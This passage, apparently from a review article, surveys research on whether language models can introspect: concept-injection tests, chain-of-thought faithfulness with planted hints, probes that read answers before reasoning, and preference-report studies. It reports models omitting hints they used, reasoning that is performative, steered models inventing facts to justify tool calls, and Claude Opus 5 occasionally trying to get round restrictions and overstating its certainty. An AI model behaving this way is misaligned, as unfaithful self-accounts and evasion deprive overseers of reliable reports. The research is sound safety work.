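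Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder by letting the model answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it couldn't draw on anything it had already written. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling ten possible positions.

| Model | Named the altered position | Said "none" when nothing had changed |
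|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Results varied a good deal around these averages. Llama's output was "none" on only 13 per cent of the unaltered trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the results don't apply to concepts in general.

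Rubin and colleagues doubt that a model needs much access to its own internal state to find the altered sentence. They trained a simple linear classifier to find it from OLMo 3 32B's activations just before the model answered. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model itself was at chance (11 per cent, since there were nine sentences). By the end of training, the classifier reached 99 per cent and the model 90 per cent. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time.

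The network's basic structure therefore carries forward a trace of the injection, and training teaches the model to use that trace in its answer. The model's reports still pass Lindsey's test of grounding, because they follow a real change in its activations. But people who ask a model to describe its internal state usually have in mind much more than reading one conspicuous trace. The finished model's accuracy also dropped from 90 to 38 per cent when the injection came at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

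The two studies got different results for random patterns. Zou's models located them at a rate below chance, perhaps because the models could answer "none". Rubin's 90 per cent is an average over equal numbers of random and concept patterns, so OLMo must have located at least 79 per cent of the random ones, even though they had no meaning.

### How training affects the answer

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection changes Gemma's answer from "no" to "yes". In their account, certain features (directions in the model's activations with a recognisable role) in the later layers produce a default "no". An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which differ by concept, and these suppress the features that produce the "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

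The default "no" comes from training. Before Gemma had learned to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect injected thoughts about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training stages. The ability to detect injected thoughts didn't appear when the model was trained on example answers, but it did when the developers trained it to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. This doesn't conflict with Rubin's finding that OLMo could locate an altered sentence before any such training, since the question of which sentence was altered has no default "no" to overcome.

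Training may also hide some of the ability. Chatbots learn to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that they also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. Part of this may be due to a lower cutoff, as when a participant in Libet's experiment decides to count a fainter urge, which would raise both rates without making the model more sensitive. But when they instead added a small trained adjustment to the activations, detection rose by 75 percentage points without more false alarms.

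Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar result without altering the model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. Its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, but the signal faded in the last few layers. After the model read an argument that AI introspection was possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while its false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

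Zou and colleagues found a comparable division among attention heads. One small group affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the researchers gave the first group the outputs it would have had without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the location. Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection, because they count detecting a change in one's own activations as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence of a separate process that represents those activations, so the two groups could agree on all of these measurements and still define introspection differently.

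All of this evidence comes from Opus 4.1, older Claude models and open models, most of them much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on the model's abilities and risks, lists no concept-injection test in its contents. In Lindsey's tests, the two most capable models did best, but capability predicted performance poorly among the others, so we can't assume that newer models are better at this.

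### Statements about feelings and goals

How much a developer should learn from a statement depends on how much more often the model makes it when it is true:

odds after the statement = odds before × (rate when true ÷ rate when false)

At the best setting, Opus 4.1 gives a correct "yes" in about 20 per cent of trials with an injected concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. If there is an even chance that a concept has been injected, a "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by about seven or more, which raises the probability from 50 to at least 87 per cent. A "no" multiplies the odds by roughly 0.8, which lowers the probability only to about 45 per cent.

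For feelings, the first ratio may be close to one. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a "pain" state into models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it from the activations at the point where the answer forms. They could also train a model to name it without error. Without that training, however the models were asked, they reported the state no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. If, for illustration, the controls produced such reports 10 per cent of the time, a report in that case would raise the probability that the state was present from 50 per cent to only 55 per cent.

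A model's failure to mention pain is thus weak evidence that it has no such state. Reports of feelings are not always reliable either. When Lindsey injected patterns for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 described emotional reactions to them. The experiment could confirm that the model had detected and named the injected concepts, but not that the emotions it described corresponded to anything in its activations.

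Anthropic compares what Opus 5 says about itself with how it behaves. In automated interviews, the model rated its own circumstances more positively and consistently than almost any earlier model did. Its apparent mood during training, use and testing was neutral to mildly positive, much like its predecessors'. Anthropic concluded that the model's welfare was broadly similar to that of earlier models, so it evidently did not treat the higher self-ratings as decisive.

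Opus 5's most frequent concern was whether its self-reports could be trusted, and 97 per cent of the time it added that it couldn't introspect reliably, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. The warning is reasonable given the evidence, but it is a self-report too. A developer can't learn much about a model's state in one interview from a sentence it produces in nearly all of them, and the model may have learned that sentence in the same way that it learned to call itself a language model. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* similarly argues that Opus 4.7, an earlier model, seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Macar's experiments make that believable, since models reported more injections after being trained on answers that affirm having thoughts instead of denying them.

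Goals are easier to check against behaviour. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. A developer could confirm that description by watching what the models chose. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it likewise relied on behavioural tests, monitoring of the model in use and analysis of its activations. The monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it covered. Anthropic judged from the attempts themselves that they served the user's task and not a goal of the model's own.

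The same assessment found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If a model can misstate how certain it is about an ordinary question, a developer should treat its denial of a hidden goal as, at most, a reason to look at what it does.

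## Whether language models can report how they reached an answer

A model that names an injected concept is reporting a state it is in, but to explain an answer, it has to report the process that produced it. People often misdescribe the process behind their own answers, even when they are sincere. With a language model, researchers can compare the explanation with a partial trace of the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for a simple sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

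### Adding 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. Asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers traced a different one, with two routes running in parallel:

| Route | What the model combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
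| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the rough estimate with the last digit gives the answer without carrying. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum.

The explanation is partly right, because the model does look up what 6 and 9 make, but the carrying seems to be invented. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process that left it with these two routes. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, someone who knew nothing about the model's computations would have given the same explanation. The model may also have taken the question as a request to show why the answer is 95, and its explanation does show that correctly.

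The evidence for the last-digit route is fairly good. The component that handles 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But the trace is incomplete. The researchers work with a simplified copy of the model, and they say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model could be carrying a one in the part they couldn't interpret, although it doesn't need to do so to reach 95.

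### Planted hints

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word goes back into the model as input, so the reasoning can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. But the model may instead have reached the answer some other way and written reasoning that merely leads up to it.

Experimenters can test whether a model reports how it reached an answer by planting a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenters can see whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Jo's *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), they found that such hints changed models' answers but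 that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Jo reports that the models acknowledged 25 to 39 per cent of the hints they used. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts the figure below 20 per cent. The two papers may be summarising different parts of the results, but on either figure the models left out most of the hints they used.

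A model's failure to mention a hint is weak evidence that it ignored the hint. Suppose a model mentions 30 per cent of the hints it uses and never claims to have used one that it didn't. If the probability that it used a particular hint is initially 50 per cent, finding no mention of the hint lowers that probability only to about 41 per cent.

But leaving out a hint isn't the same as giving a false account, since nobody asked the model to list everything that influenced it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train these models mainly to get the right answer, so informing a reader is at most a side effect. It also notes that, in Chen's tests, this training at first made the reasoning more faithful, but the improvement stopped well short of full disclosure.

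These rates come from models available in 2025, and newer ones may differ. Researchers can also look for reasoning driven by a hint without relying on the model's text. Jo cites a 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that detected it using activations from before the model wrote anything. Their method worked at least as well as having another model read the whole chain of thought.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

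If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, its activations at that point should show which answer it will give. Cox and colleagues looked for this in five small models, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, let the model reason and answer, and then sorted the recordings by its final answer:

direction = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

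For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in this direction. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, one of the two largest models.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
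|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Before the models wrote any reasoning, their answers were hardest to predict on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Across all five models, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on that task and was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour. So at least on easy questions, a model often has what it needs to answer before it writes any reasoning.

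Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Just before the first word of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then returned to almost 1 by the end. The early reading agreed with the one at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

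A high AUC is less surprising if the model can recognise an anachronism when it reads the question and usually answers such questions correctly. Anything in its activations that marks the anachronism will then also predict its answer. Cox and colleagues roughly accept this, since they think the direction represents general ideas such as "implausible" or "impossible" and doubt that the model separately represents the answer it is going to give. They still call such an idea a pre-committed answer, because it is enough to determine the answer in context.

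Their other results suggest that the commitment can be quite weak. They took 50 correct answers from each model on each task and replaced the reasoning with reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the answer was almost perfectly readable beforehand, more than half the answers changed in every model. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Gemma 2 9B was the main exception. Its answers about sports were readable with an AUC of 0.956, yet 52 per cent of them changed. The dots may have confused it, since it answers 78 per cent of these questions correctly when told not to reason.

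### Changing the early state

Both groups also tried to change the model's answer by adding or subtracting the direction they had found, much as in concept injection. A strong change in any direction can leave a model guessing, which flips about half of its yes-or-no answers, so Cox and colleagues also tested equally large changes in unrelated directions. The direction they had found flipped more answers than the unrelated ones did, most clearly in the two largest models.

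Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed the models towards calling a tool in 100 cases where they normally wouldn't, and away from it in 100 cases where they would. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and question set | Pushed away from a tool | Pushed towards a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
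| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on what the direction represents.

The written reasoning often adapted to the change. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model said that it couldn't play music. The altered model reasoned that the user wanted the song and concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the altered responses. They agreed on 58 of Qwen's switches towards a tool on the first question set, and judged that in 53 of those the model had invented facts or wishes to support the call. Similarly, one of Cox's altered models wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible.

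Cox and colleagues also found cases where the reasoning stayed correct but the altered answer didn't follow from it. They take these as evidence that the early state can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. But they acknowledge that they may have influenced the final word directly, because they kept adding the direction at every token, including those where the model gave its answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept adding their direction while the model wrote. A cleaner test would change the activations only once, just before the reasoning starts.

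Qwen was also easier to push when it reasoned than when it didn't. On the first question set, the strongest push towards a tool changed 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. The altered reasoning probably helped cause some of the switches, since reasoning that only justified a final decision would be unlikely to double the effect. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on a model trained to reason, they could partly read the answer in advance but had little success in changing it.

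### Answers that form along the way

Boppana and colleagues tracked when the answer could be identified during the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point, they used a trained probe to predict the answer from the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model check whether the text so far had reached an answer. They call reasoning performative when the first two methods reveal the answer well before the text does.

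On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often identify both models' final answers from the start. In 215 of 522 runs, its confidence in R1's final answer was at least 90 per cent from the first step to the last. In one of these runs, R1 still wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times.

On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the outside reader gained accuracy. For R1, the gap between those rates was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, respectively, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may be performative too.

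Even on MMLU, the reasoning sometimes changed the answer. R1 was 90 per cent confident in one answer to a question about Python until it noted that the question concerned version 3, not version 2. The text and the probe's reading then switched at about the same time. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation 0.020 times per step in runs where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, compared with 0.045 in the other runs. Such phrases therefore seem to carry some information about whether the answer is still open, but they didn't reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's reading.

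A decision can also become detectable very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that could decline to act. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe of its activations could predict the decision with an AUC of no more than 0.68, barely better than the 0.63 available from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but by then the activations may simply reflect what the model has just written.

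Jo's experiment shows that an early reading of a model's activations can differ from its eventual answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to predict Qwen's answer from its activations just before it first committed to one. In five of the six tested runs where Qwen went on to say "drive", the second model predicted "walk".

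This could mean that Qwen leaned towards the wrong answer and corrected itself at the last moment, or that the reader was unreliable. When the reader was given activations from the words of the recommendation itself, it recognised "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only two if asked openly what the answer would be. One model, one question and six runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

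### When is an answer settled?

These experiments have advantages over the human ones. The readiness potential is usually visible only when averaged over many movements, but researchers can record all of a model's activations in a single run. They can also rerun a question with one thing changed, and they know which words the model had written at any point.

Researchers still have to define when a model has decided on an answer. As with an intention that grows gradually, the time depends on the cutoff they choose, in this case for the probe's confidence. That confidence measures how well the answer can be predicted from the activations, and it may be high before the model has decided, just as one can often predict what a person will choose before she has made up her mind.

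Rerunning the model is a more direct test. A researcher could stop the reasoning at some point and let the model continue from there 100 times. If all 100 continuations end in the same answer, that answer is settled for practical purposes, but if only 60 do, it is merely likely. Boppana and colleagues note that this resampling can reveal causes but takes a great deal of computation for large models and long reasoning. The researcher would also need a record of the activations to show what had settled the answer.

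### Models with known preferences

Giving a model reasons that nobody could guess helps test whether it can report its reasons accurately. Plunkett and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau built on their method in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with random preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might choose between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute has a hidden weight between −100 and 100, and Gregor prefers the machine with the higher weighted total. During training, the model sees which machine he prefers in many such pairs, but never sees the weights.

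In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, and it couldn't use common sense to guess a character's random preferences. The researchers averaged 24 reports for each character and fitted a second set of weights to 16 of the model's choices. They call the correlation between the two sets faithfulness. Morris and colleagues used much the same approach with people choosing homes and films.

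The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose well before it could report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights fitted to its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the faithfulness of its reports was only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the model had not been trained to give reports. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report, and the correlations for two of them were negative by the end. Atkinson's team also cites Plunkett's work as showing that training can improve such reports.

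A correlation can miss errors. If the true weights are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, a report of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 correlates perfectly with them, even though it doesn't show that the character dislikes two of the attributes. But high average correlations across 100 random characters can't be luck, and they show that the model has information about its trained preferences and can express it in numbers.

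It is less clear that the model is reporting how it decided. The question is about "your decision", but the model hasn't made one in that conversation. It may have learned something like "Gregor hates noise" and used it both to make choices and to describe him. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, that would be knowledge of a content, whereas the explanation of 36 + 59 was about a process.

Researchers have also compared models with outside observers. Atkinson and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. But they also cite Song, Hu and Mahowald, who found that models' apparent advantage in reporting on their own knowledge of language came largely from similarity between models. A similar model can make the same judgements without access to the tested model's activations.

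### A signature of faithful reports

Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked inside the models for evidence that a report and a choice have the same cause. They created 32 pairs of models by training small sets of additional weights on top of the two versions of Qwen3-32B. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and chose accurately, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences faithfully.

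The researchers then turned the additional weights on gradually and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's output, once for choices and once for reports. The similarity between the two sets of contributions is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

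In both the faithful and unfaithful models, reports depended most on layer 38 of 64. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. A preference stored at layer 49 may come too late for the model to put it into words. Another experiment supports this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

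These similarities are only estimates of cause, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task came back. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This measurement doesn't require understanding the report, so the method might one day help with reports that can't be checked against behaviour.

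Similarity scores can't yet be used to determine whether a particular model is faithful. They averaged 0.34 in the faithful group, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and 0.08 in the unfaithful group, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one faithful model in six would score below the unfaithful average, while an unfaithful model would rarely reach the faithful average. A high score would therefore be better evidence that a model is faithful than a low score would be that it isn't. The researchers suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is accurate but has a different cause from its choices.

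Another weakness of the comparison is that every faithful model was built on the later version of Qwen and every unfaithful one on the earlier version. The later version's extra training may have changed the similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the reports. To check this, the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier version alone, where the reports varied in faithfulness. Characters with higher similarity tended to have more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.
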